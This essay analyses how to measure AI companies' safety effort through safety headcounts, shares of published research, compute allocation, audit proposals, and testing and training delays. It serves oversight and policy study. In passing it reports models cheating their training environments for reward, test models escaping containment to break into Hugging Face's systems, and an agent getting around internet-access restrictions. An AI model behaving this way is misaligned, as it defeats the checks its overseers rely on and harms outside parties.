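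Employees also choose between companies partly on safety. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that many recruits joined because of the company's reputation for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the employers they turned down. All of these groups can reward a company for seeming careful, by working for it, buying its shares or leaving it unregulated, though none of them pays it per safety researcher.

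### 373 people out of 11,000

Olson's March 2026 Bloomberg Opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated how many people work full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The companies had declined to give her figures, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources. Glass.ai identified 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4 percent. Anthropic had 119 of them, and the other three companies had 254 combined.

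The estimate could be too high or too low. Glass.ai included fellows on temporary contracts and people who take part in bug bounties, which pay for reports of faults. Some of them may not be employees, in which case they inflate the 373 but not the 11,000. Glass.ai looked for safety work among people with uninformative titles such as "member of technical staff", but it would have missed anyone whose work left no trace online. A company whose staff write sparse profiles would therefore appear to have fewer safety staff than it does.

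The companies probably had little chance to manipulate the result, because most employees would have written their profiles without expecting anyone to count them. That could change if someone repeated the count every year, since a company could add "safety" to 500 job titles with almost no effort.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low, but again gave no figures of their own. xAI did not reply. Anthropic said that safety was "not siloed into one function" and that the estimate of 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose daily job is reducing risks from advanced AI.

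Anthropic's objection could matter a good deal. Suppose a company has 100 full-time safety staff and 400 engineers who each spend a fifth of their time on safety. The engineers do as much safety work as 80 full-time staff, but a search for safety jobs would find only the 100 full-time staff.

In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments, the practice tasks on which a model earns rewards, for about a month. Models had been learning to collect rewards by cheating, and the company asked the people responsible for each environment to test and repair it. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic flagged over 10 percent of the environments for problems. Anyone who spent that month repairing them was doing safety work, even if their job title didn't mention safety.

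However, some of the environments were broken, and repairing a broken task probably also makes the model better at its job. Once a company counts work with a commercial purpose as safety work, it is hard to decide what to exclude. *The Checklist*, an essay written from inside an AI company, argues that the company's safety research depends largely on access to the most advanced technology, and that staying close to the frontier is therefore perhaps its top priority for now. By that reasoning, almost everyone who helps build the next model contributes to safety.

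Olson takes the companies' silence about their numbers as a sign that safety may not be the priority they claim, but this is weak evidence. A company with an impressive number has a reason to publish it, but also reasons not to, because the number would depend on a disputed definition and critics would quote it after every reorganisation. None of the companies gave Olson a figure, so their silence also can't help an observer choose between them.

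Her broader claim, that few people at these companies work full time on safety, would hold even with a large error in the count. If Glass.ai missed two safety workers for each one it found, the share would still be only about 10 percent. But the count is too rough to rank the companies or to detect modest changes from year to year.

It is also unclear what share would be enough. Olson mentions that a core team of roughly a dozen people at DeepMind, a company of about 4,000, did most of the protein research that won its chief executive a Nobel Prize. She uses the example to show how much publicity a small humanitarian project can attract, but it also shows that 0.3 percent of a workforce can do very important work if the team is good and has the resources it needs. For safety researchers, those resources include computing power, which a headcount leaves out.

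### When the rest of the company grows

Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. The 119 safety staff Glass.ai counted would be 12.7 percent of the earlier workforce and 2.2 percent of the later one. If a company hires thousands of salespeople, the share of its staff who work on safety can fall by four fifths even if nobody leaves a safety team.

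Output per employee has also changed. Mint, citing the prospectus, reports that the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude wrote 90 percent of the contributions in September. Lines of code exaggerate the gain, but a safety engineer with these tools can presumably do more than one could in 2024, and so can the engineers who make models more powerful. If AI speeds up work on making models more powerful more than it does safety research, safety could fall behind while its share of the staff stays the same.

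### Moving engineers to safety work

Within months of the Glass.ai count, Anthropic temporarily moved more people to security and related work than Glass.ai had found in all of Anthropic's safety jobs. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced another move. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that dozens of technical employees had already switched to safety projects and more than 100 others were following. OpenAI reportedly moved engineers to security too, although the evidence is weaker.

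| | Anthropic, spring 2026 | Anthropic, announced November 2026 | OpenAI, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People moved | About 150 product engineers and some researchers | More than 100, after dozens earlier | A quarter of production engineers |
| New work | Security, reliability, privacy and safeguards | Alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards | Security infrastructure |
| Duration | Until each team met set criteria, mostly by early summer | Not reported | Not reported |
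| Basis for the figure | Company's own account | Chief executive's essay | One unnamed person |

(Alignment is the work of making a model behave as its developers intend, and safeguards are measures that prevent people from using it for harm.)

Adding the 150 and the 100 to the original 119 would not give a meaningful count of Anthropic's safety staff, because most of the teams that moved in the spring had met the conditions for returning by early summer, and some people may have moved twice. The total would be 369, or 7 percent of the company's September workforce instead of 2.2 percent.

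How long people stay matters as much as how many there are. If the 150 product engineers each stayed for three months, they supplied 37.5 person-years of work in total. A hundred people who each stayed for a year would supply 100 person-years, although the announced headcount would be smaller.

Skill is harder to judge from outside. The dozens who moved before November came mainly from the teams that train models and run them for users. They know how the models work, which should help with monitoring them. But someone who has spent years making training faster may need months to learn how to tell whether a model is hiding its reasoning. Until then, experienced colleagues have to teach the newcomer, so safety work could slow down at first.

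The November move includes some senior technical leaders, who can bring authority and experience to a project. Anthropic also gives up a lot by taking them away from building the next model, so moving them is a signal backed by sacrifice, like the long hours that law firms look for. The sacrifice may be smaller than it looks, though, because Anthropic had also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and some of the people who would have worked on it may have had less to do.

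The timing is open to interpretation. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* notes that the announcement came two weeks after Anthropic sold shares to the public. Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. A company that only wanted to impress cautious investors would have done better to announce the decision before the sale, but one that feared alarming them would have waited.

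The number of safety staff depends heavily on whether security counts as safety. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* treats security as one of four main areas, along with safeguards, alignment and policy, because someone who stole a model could do harm with it. But security also protects the company's trade secrets, and a company with no concern for the public would still pay for it. Reliability, where some of the 150 product engineers also went, often just means keeping a service running. A strict count of people working to prevent harm might exclude many of these engineers.

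The same doubt applies to OpenAI. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* cites a single person familiar with the matter for the claim that a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers were transferred, and it doesn't give the number of engineers. The article is mainly about the risk of foreign governments or other outsiders obtaining OpenAI's technology. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company invests heavily in security.

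Even when a company really does move many people to security work, it can leave the most important gap open. While Anthropic's engineers were strengthening its internal systems in the spring, its models were getting into outside systems during tests run by other organisations. Anthropic later acknowledged that its work on containing and monitoring models had missed such tests "above all". In a subsequent assessment of the incidents, it also wrote that its pre-release auditing had not revealed misalignment this severe. Neither problem could be seen from the number of people moved, which measured how much effort went into security and not whether that effort went where the danger was.

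### Safety's share of published research

Unlike job titles, papers let anyone read what the work was. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, an analysis posted online in January 2026, collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 posts from Anthropic's blog and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index. It gave their titles to one of Google's Gemini models, which estimated the probability that each item was about safety, capabilities (making models more powerful) or something else. The author then rounded each safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve for each company to show how safety's share had changed over time.

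DeepMind ranked below the other two, though its share seemed to be improving slightly. OpenAI did better than its reputation and was also improving. Anthropic's share showed a "very robust downwards trend", and the author thought that someone looking only at current output might rank Anthropic and OpenAI equally.

This ranking is fragile. Rounding discards a lot of information. If ten items each have a 40 percent chance of being about safety, about four of them probably are, but rounding counts none. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, or about six a year, so reclassifying one would change that year's share by about 17 percentage points. The fitted curve smooths out such jumps but cannot correct classification errors caused by misleading titles.

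The items also differ between companies. DeepMind's index lists research papers, while the other two companies choose what to feature on their blogs. The author therefore thought DeepMind's figure was the closest of the three to the true share of researchers' time, which makes DeepMind's low rank unfair.

The decline in Anthropic's share of safety papers may have a harmless explanation too. If a company publishes ten safety papers and two others in one year, and 15 of each in a later year, it has published five more safety papers, but their share of the total has fallen from 83 to 50 percent. The author suggests that something like this may have happened as Anthropic began to publish more about products such as Claude Code.

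Secrecy can distort safety's share of published papers in either direction. A discovery that makes models more powerful is commercially valuable, so a company may keep it from competitors while publishing its safety research freely. Safety would then make up a larger share of the papers than of the work. But companies also hold back safety research. A former OpenAI employee told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI, and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. The January analysis mentions similar complaints from safety researchers at DeepMind, although only from people its author knows.

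Paper counts are also an uncertain measure of safety work because papers bring publicity. If responsible practices attract recruits, as Amodei says, a safety paper can help a company hire people even if the finding is minor, while an engineer who repairs a dangerous fault without publishing adds nothing to the count. Research with two purposes is hard to classify. A method that stops a model from cheating on programming tasks makes it both safer and better at programming, so whether the paper counts as safety research may depend on which benefit the title mentions.

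The January analysis calls the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) a much better version of the same exercise, though it was referring to an earlier edition. For the index, seven experts grade companies on evidence about 37 aspects of their conduct. Unlike a classifier given only titles, the experts can judge whether a piece of research addresses a serious danger. Their evidence is only partly independent of the companies, because it includes the companies' published documents and, for five of the nine, answers to a questionnaire.

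The July 2026 edition gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+, and OpenAI a C. In the index's section on technical safety research and plans for controlling highly advanced AI, both received a D+ and DeepMind a D. This order matches the count of publications. xAI received an F, and the index found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" there.

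## The share of computing power that AI companies give to safety

Safety researchers need computing power, or compute, because many of their experiments involve training large models or running them thousands of times. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, writes that in 2023 OpenAI promised to use 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to align superintelligence, meaning AI systems far more capable than people.

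The promise could mean very different amounts of computing. Suppose a company has secured 1,000 chips and promises a fifth of them over four years. If it gives the researchers 200 chips for all four years, they get 800 chip-years of computing. If it starts with 50 chips and adds 50 more each year, they get 500. If it hands over all 200 at the start of the fourth year, they get 200. The company could claim to have kept its word in each case. "Secured" is also ambiguous, since it may or may not cover chips that the company has ordered but not received.

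The words "to date" matter even more, because they tie the promise to the chips OpenAI had in 2023. In a scenario for the coming years, Gan assumes that a company's compute doubles every six months. At that rate, a fifth of today's compute is 5 percent of the total after one year and 1.25 percent after two. A company could then keep such a promise in full while giving safety only one-sixteenth of the share that people would expect if they remembered the promise as "20 percent of OpenAI's compute."

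Someone also has to decide which jobs count. A test of whether a new model lies could count as alignment research or as a routine step in preparing a product. To check the promise, an outsider would need to know how much compute OpenAI had in 2023 and what researchers later ran on it. Companies rarely disclose how they allocate compute, as Denain and Wu (2026) note in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

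The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*, which summarises a New Yorker profile of chief executive Sam Altman, reports that OpenAI disbanded safety-focused teams and allegedly scaled back safety measures. This is only indirect evidence of how much computing power the teams received. A company that disbands such teams probably values their work less than it once did, but the teams could have received all the compute they were due before that, or hardly any.

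### Anthropic's figures for one week in July

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, covers how much of the company's research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it allocates compute. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. For research carried out by AI itself, the share was 12 percent.

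The week ran from 13 to 20 July. According to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), safety work included alignment, evaluations and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model).

News reports disagree about what the 12 percent measures. Soni, Infobae, Raj's *AI is now building AI* and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* take it as safety's share of the compute used in AI-driven research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that AI-driven research made up 12 percent of all research compute, in which case the figure would not measure safety work. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives 6 to 12 percent "depending on the type of research being done", which fits the first reading, although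 she calls the work "safety monitoring". The first reading is therefore the most likely, though news outlets can copy one another's mistakes.

On that reading, if AI-driven research is part of the same total, it can use at most half of the research compute, because 12 percent of any larger share would exceed the 6 percent that all safety work received. If it used a quarter, 3 of safety's 6 percentage points would come from AI-driven research, and safety would get only 4 percent of the remaining compute.

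One possible reason for the higher share is that the largest training jobs fall outside AI-driven research. These jobs use a lot of compute and count as capability work, so leaving them out would raise safety's share of the rest. Leaving out only the final training runs that produce released models would probably explain little of the difference. Denain and Wu estimate that such runs took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. If Anthropic's proportion were similar, leaving them out would raise safety's share from 6 percent to only 6.6 percent. Large experiments may account for more of the gap, or Anthropic's safety researchers may hand over more of their work to AI agents.

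### Why 6 percent could understate the work

Anthropic considers its figures conservative. Soni reports that the company counted compute as capability work when that compute advanced safety and capability equally. If, hypothetically, 6 percent of research compute went to safety alone and another 6 percent served both purposes equally, this method would put safety's share at 6 percent. Counting half of the shared compute would give 9 percent, and counting all of it would give 12 percent.

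Anthropic also cautioned that compute is an imperfect measure of how much a company focuses on safety. Some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power, according to Business Today, and Raj adds that it can take a lot of time but less compute than training a leading model. A researcher who spends a month reading a model's answers for signs of deception uses hardly any compute. If a company has 100 safety researchers and 900 others, and each of the others uses twice as much compute as a safety researcher, then safety has 10 percent of the researchers but about 5 percent of the compute.

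A figure of 6 percent of compute is hard to compare with spending targets, because budgets also include salaries. Gan cites a 2024 proposal by Bengio and colleagues that at least a third of AI research budgets should go to safety and ethical use. A company whose safety research relied heavily on people could come closer to that target than its share of compute suggests. Anthropic would still need to spend a great deal on safety staff to reach a third.

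Hours of chip use can also overstate safety work. Denain and Wu point out that experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final training runs, because jobs fail and researchers stop to look for faults. If safety jobs took 6 percent of chip-hours but kept the chips half as busy as other jobs did, they would account for about 3 percent of the calculations.

A single week is a small sample. Gan quotes Anthropic as saying that its compute is "a single, fungible pool" that it allocates among research, model development, customers and internal use. A company that can move chips so freely might give safety 6 percent of its compute one week and 3 percent the next, when a large training run begins. Anthropic plans to publish the measurements regularly, which would show how much they vary. But if the staff knew the sample weeks in advance, they could schedule safety experiments for those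 weeks, just as audit teams work harder on the audits they expect their firm to inspect.

Compute still has an advantage over job titles as a sign of commitment. Anthropic has historically needed more compute than was available, according to the same company document, so each chip-hour used for safety research is one that it cannot sell to a customer or use to build a better model.

### A surcharge on OpenAI's riskiest work

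In August 2026, OpenAI described a new monitoring system for its riskiest work, after models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, the system adds about 20 percent to the computing power used by whatever it covers, and OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the increase.

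The 20 percent is the compute that monitoring adds relative to the compute used by the monitored work, not a share of OpenAI's total. If a company uses 100 units of compute and monitors 10 of them, monitoring adds 2 units, or just under 2 percent of the new total of 102. Even if it monitored all 100, the extra 20 units would be about 17 percent of the new total of 120.

The amount of monitoring also grows with the amount of risky work. If the company in this example doubled its monitored work from 10 units to 20, monitoring would rise from 2 units to 4. An observer who counted monitoring as safety work would conclude that the company had doubled its safety effort, although it would be watching each risky job no more closely than before. If engineers found a way to do the same checks with half the compute, the company's safety effort would appear to shrink.

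### The same company at 4, 6 or 8 percent

Anthropic divided its safety compute by the compute it used for research. It could also have divided by all its compute, and the choice makes a large difference. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly publish how they use their compute, and give an example of what such a disclosure might look like. The company in their example uses its compute as follows:

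| Use | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the results also help train models | 2% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% |
| Capabilities research | 64% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

Safeguard classifiers are programs that check whether people are misusing a model. If all the "other research" is safety research, the company can truthfully report that safety gets 4 percent of all its compute, or 5.9 percent of its research compute, since research gets 68 percent of the total. If it also counts the safeguard classifiers as safety, it can report 8 percent of all compute.

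Anthropic's 6 percent, like the example's 5.9 percent, is a share of research compute. If research took 68 percent of Anthropic's total compute, as in the example, safety research would have received about 4 percent of the total. A rival that reported spending 5 percent of all its compute on safety research would then be giving it a larger share than Anthropic, despite publishing a smaller number.

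Suppose the company in the example cuts its total research from 68 units of computing power to 34 and uses the other 34 to serve customers. Safety research and the safeguard classifiers get the same amount as before.

| Counted as safety | Divided by | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other research | All compute | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Other research | All research | 5.9% | 11.8% |
| Other research and classifiers | All compute | 8.0% | 8.0% |
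| Other research and classifiers | All research and classifiers | 11.1% | 21.1% |

If a company halves its research computing power but leaves the amount for safety unchanged, safety's share doubles, for example from 5.9 to 11.8 percent. This doesn't mean that safety effort has doubled, since the company runs no additional safety experiments. The cut may still make the world safer, because it slows the development of more dangerous models and gives safety researchers more time to study existing ones. Safety's share could also rise during a pause like the one OpenAI announced in August, when it stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. This would happen if the company used the freed chips to serve customers or left them idle.

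A large shift in how a company uses its compute can also make a real increase in one kind of research look larger than it is. In the version of the proposal that Larsen and Dean (2026) posted on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, the same company cuts capabilities research from 64 to 19 percent of all its compute and raises other research from 4 to 11 percent. If the company's total compute stays the same, other research gets 2.75 times as much as before, but its share of research compute rises more than sixfold, from 5.9 to 36.7 percent.

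The classifiers' share also rises from 4 to 11 percent, roughly in proportion to the compute that serves customers. More customers mean more conversations to check, so most of the increase would maintain the existing level of protection.

Over longer periods, growth can have the opposite effect, lowering safety's share even as safety research gets more compute, as may have happened with Anthropic's safety papers. Publishing chip-hours alongside the percentage would resolve this, but companies may be reluctant to let competitors see how much compute they have.

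### How an outside audit would work

Anthropic measured its own compute and chose its own definitions. Dean and Larsen's proposal would let outsiders check such figures in four steps:

1. **Logging.** The company records every job that runs on its chips and how many chip-hours it uses. For a research job, the log also gives the owner, the code and data, and any other jobs or AI agents that the job started. For a monitoring job, it identifies the work being monitored.
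2. **Classification.** People and AI systems sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. The company converts hours on different chips into a common unit and estimates how much of its compute sits idle, for example because the chips are spares or not yet in service.
3. **Disclosure.** The company publishes the results, perhaps every two weeks, together with its method and an estimate of the error. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it has classified as non-capabilities work.
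4. **Verification.** An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

The conversion in the second step prevents a company from looking generous by giving safety researchers its oldest chips. Suppose safety jobs take 10 of every 100 chip-hours, and a new chip does three times as much work per hour as an old one. If all the safety jobs run on old chips and everything else runs on new ones, safety gets about 3.6 percent of the computing power.

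Dean and Larsen would choose projects at random in proportion to the compute each one uses, so the sample would catch large errors more reliably than small ones. If projects that really belong under capabilities use a tenth of the compute reported as non-capabilities, a sample of 30 has about a 96 percent chance of including at least one. If they use only 2 percent, the chance is about 45 percent. Someone must then recognise from the project's description that it belongs under capabilities, which will be difficult if the company has described it in a flattering way.

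Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown in AI development when companies have strong reasons to cheat. With additional measures, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent. That would be accurate enough for the proposal's purpose, which is to check whether a company has cut capabilities research from 64 percent of its compute to 19 percent. Estimating safety effort is harder. If the 6 percent refers to all of a company's compute, the possible error is larger than the 4 percent that goes to other research in their example.

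### Misclassified work and missing compute

Misclassification can greatly distort small categories. If the company in the example relabelled 4 of its 64 points of capabilities research as safety research, reported capabilities research would fall by only a sixteenth, but reported safety research would double. The safety figure could rise without any new work, just as Chinese firms' research figures did when they reported office costs as research. Nobody would have to lie, because researchers whose work serves both purposes can honestly choose the label the company would prefer.

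Dean and Larsen's proposed definition guards against this by counting work as capabilities work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Under Anthropic's rule, as Soni reports it, work that advanced both equally counted as capabilities work, so a project that mostly improved safety but also made models slightly more powerful could presumably still count as safety. The same company could therefore report a lower safety share under Dean and Larsen's definition than under Anthropic's.

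Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would also rather count too much as capabilities work than too little. They think the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect classification. The simplest definition that companies could not easily evade would count everything they do as capabilities work, but then companies under a cap could not use their remaining compute on safety. The paper therefore excludes some narrow safety activities and some narrow product development from that category.

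These choices make sense for limiting how fast AI advances, but they make the remaining category a poor estimate of safety effort. It includes some product development unrelated to safety and excludes safety research that also improves capabilities. Westover and Sheffield also treat work that needs little compute as negligible, which is reasonable for restricting compute. But some of the most useful safety research may consist of a few people thinking carefully about how a model could deceive them.

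A reported split can also be wrong because the company left out some of its compute. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, explains that auditors have to confirm both that the compute they can see matches the claimed split and that the company uses none elsewhere. In the example, safety research gets 4 of 68 units of research compute. If the company left out another 32 units of capabilities research done on outside computers, safety's true share of research compute would be 4 percent instead of the reported 5.9, even if the auditor had classified every recorded job correctly.

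Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to disclose their figures through channels where false reports carry penalties. They suggest starting with the safety frameworks that companies publish under SB 53, a California law on advanced AI, and moving later to financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation. A chief executive who could be penalized for a false figure would have a reason to have it checked internally before signing. Penalties are less effective when people honestly disagree about what a project is for.

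Outsiders may also have to accept an auditor's conclusion without seeing the evidence for it. Anthropic intends to give independent evaluators access to internal systems and data so that they can monitor figures such as its compute allocation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how such access can work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, not how much of that research was about safety. It could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers.

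METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know what kind of gap there is. But METR considered much of the redacted evidence open to more than one interpretation, and readers who might have interpreted it differently cannot examine it. An audit of compute might have less of this problem, because a company can publish a percentage without revealing how its experiments work, although descriptions of individual projects would reveal more.

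### Whether customers or capability research should give up compute

A company that wants to give safety more compute has to take it from something else, unless it has idle chips or buys more. Gan models a period of very rapid AI progress and compares the two main sources, serving customers and capability research. The company in the model starts with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers.

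Suppose an AI company uses 45 percent of its computing power to serve customers, 50 percent for capability research and 5 percent for safety research. It could double safety's share to 10 percent by cutting either customers to 40 percent or capability research to 45 percent. Safety research gets the same compute either way, but its share of all research compute would be 16.7 percent in the first case and 18.2 percent in the second. An outsider who saw only the share of research compute might wrongly think that the company had done more for safety in the second case.

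The two choices have different consequences for the speed of AI progress. In Gan's model, capability F advances at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) · (xK)^ε.

Here K is the company's total compute, x is the share that goes to capability research, and φ(F) is the research productivity of a model with capability F. ε, which Gan sets at one half, determines how strongly progress responds to compute. Cutting x from 50 to 45 percent multiplies the rate of progress by the square root of 0.9, so research at any given level of capability is about 5 percent slower. Under Gan's other assumptions, the company would reach the most advanced model in about 18.6 months instead of 18. If the company took the compute from customers instead, the date would not change.

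The delay gives safety researchers longer to learn before each more capable model arrives, but it also exposes people to the danger from each existing model for longer. Customers have to wait longer for better models, and perhaps for more compute too, because the company needs chips for capability research until it has built the most advanced model.

Whether customers lose less service when safety's compute comes from them or from capability research depends mainly on what happens to the research chips when that research ends. If the chips can serve customers immediately, customers' share of compute jumps from 45 to 95 percent. Taking compute from research would delay that jump, so customers lose less by giving up some compute now. If the chips are unsuitable for serving customers, a delay matters much less, and the compute should come from capability research. In Gan's baseline, taking compute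 from customers is the better choice only if their later share would be above 63.5 percent.

The best source of extra safety compute also depends on how much compute capability research already has, because a company that gives it a lot loses little time by cutting it slightly. Gan calculates that capability research becomes the better source once its share of compute exceeds about 64 percent, even if customers could use every freed chip. One leading AI company's 2026 accounts show that at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. If nearly all of that was capability research, Gan's model implies that the company should take extra safety compute from capability research.

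Larsen and Dean would also take computing power from capabilities research, but mainly to slow AI progress. In their example, most of that compute goes to customers, whose share rises from 19 to 51 percent, and a smaller part goes to other research. They roughly estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which progress accelerates rapidly as AI improves itself. They say they are not very confident in any single detail of the proposal.

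Gan's scenario assumes a 75 percent probability of catastrophe if the company keeps its original allocation. Taking extra safety compute from customers, and using more of it early, reduces this to 51 percent. If the starting probability is 25 percent, the same change reduces it to 14 percent. Also allowing cuts to capability research lowers the probability by less than one further percentage point in the baseline, where the company can take only a limited amount from customers. These probabilities follow from assumptions about risk and about how quickly safety research produces useful knowledge, so they are better for comparing policies than for predicting outcomes.

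One of Gan's assumptions, that safety knowledge grows with safety's share of compute rather than the amount, affects how to read every percentage that companies publish. It could be roughly right if each new generation of models takes proportionally more compute to study. A promise tied to the compute a company had in 2023 would then contribute less and less to safety as its models grew. If the amount matters instead, a fast-growing company could learn more about safety every year even while safety's share fell.

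Timing also matters, because what researchers learn early can make every later model safer. Gan therefore recommends giving safety more compute, relative to customers, at the beginning than at the end. If two companies both average 10 percent over 18 months, the one that waited until its models were already dangerous would probably achieve less protection.

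## Testing time, delays and inspections at AI companies

Besides people and computing power, an AI company can devote time to safety, by testing a model for longer before release or postponing work on the next one. Public release dates make this time look easier to measure from outside than it is, because they don't show when testing began, who did it or what they looked for.

### Shorter tests before release

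In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to examine new models, down from months. Testers had spent about six months on GPT-4, which came out in 2023, and one of them told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into the work. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

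Automation could let a company shorten testing without making it less thorough. People running 400 set tests by hand at ten a day need 40 days, while software might run them overnight. Automation helps less when testers are looking for dangers that nobody has listed, because they use each answer from the model to decide what to try next. If a team has a 3 percent chance each day of finding a particular hidden fault, it has an 84 percent chance of finding it in 60 days but only a 14 percent chance in five. To have the same chance in five days as in 60, the team would need tools that made it 12 times as fast.

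Nobody can tell from the number of days whether the tools are that good. A company could find out by planting faults in a model and counting how many the old and new methods uncover in the time allowed, much as researchers test doctors by sending them actors posing as patients.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, asks them to give evaluators adequate time, computing power, staff and access to the model. How much is adequate depends on the model and the tools. A minimum number of days would be easier to enforce, but it would soon be out of date, and a company could meet it even if it left the model untouched for half the period.

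Testing just before release can also come too late. In July 2026, an unreleased model escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it tests whether models secretly work against their developers and wants to work inside the companies. The order of events still supports the argument, and even six months of testing before release would have started too late.

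### What the delays cost

Like a junior lawyer's late nights, a delay can be a costly signal, because rivals keep working in the meantime. Its value as a signal depends on how much the company gave up and how much choice it had.

OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 covered one kind of training. The company also held back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company was shifting resources to safety at the same time. In September, an agent in training got around a restriction on its internet access, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI then paused other training and evaluation of its most capable models and stopped letting them use tools. It also halted the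 rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

The September pause probably cost more per day, since it stopped more kinds of work. Outsiders can't estimate the cost of either pause without knowing what the affected staff and chips did instead. Both pauses also followed accidents. A company whose agents have just broken into another firm's systems may have to stop and find the fault even if it cares little about safety, so the pauses are weaker evidence of its priorities than a voluntary delay would be.

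On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it was postponing its next model from November to January. This delay comes closer to being voluntary, because by Anthropic's own account no incident prompted it. According to WSOC-TV, chief executive Dario Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a 13-week lead. METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it did before October 2025, so a six-week delay at the new speed would lose as much progress as a delay of about 12 weeks at the old one.

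profile.ru's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* cites a footnote in which Amodei says that smaller-scale work continues and will make up some of Anthropic's delay, though far from all of it. If that work made up a third of a six-week delay, the real delay would be four weeks. How much Anthropic loses also depends on whether rivals slow down, and Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that Google released four advanced models between mid-October and 18 November.

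Scripps News reports that Anthropic is using the time to move staff to safety projects and set up computing systems that better protect its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model works. The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse.

Anthropic also delays some research by committing not to use a model that advances the frontier for research on more powerful models until 14 days after training it, though safety research may go ahead. How much this slows progress depends on how much better the new model is than the old one, which researchers can still use. It also depends on what counts as safety research, since a broad definition would let much of the work continue.

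### Publicity, regulation or safety

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. It also notes that the company kept releasing products that customers pay for, including updated versions of two leading models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

There is some independent evidence that the delay happened. In the prospectus it filed on 26 October, Anthropic had already told investors that it had put off training a new model for more than a month to guard against theft. A false statement there could have legal consequences, so even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something. The disclosure also weakens the suspicion that the company hid the delay until after it had sold its shares, though far more people heard about the delay on 30 November.

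The shares rose 15.9 percent that day, so investors do not seem to have regarded the delay as a disaster. Part of the rise may have come from index funds rather than the essay, because the funds had to buy the stock when MSCI, a company that compiles share indexes, added it to its indexes the same day. But if announcing a delay raises a company's share price, even a company that cares little about safety has a reason to announce one, which makes a delay much weaker evidence that a company cares about safety.

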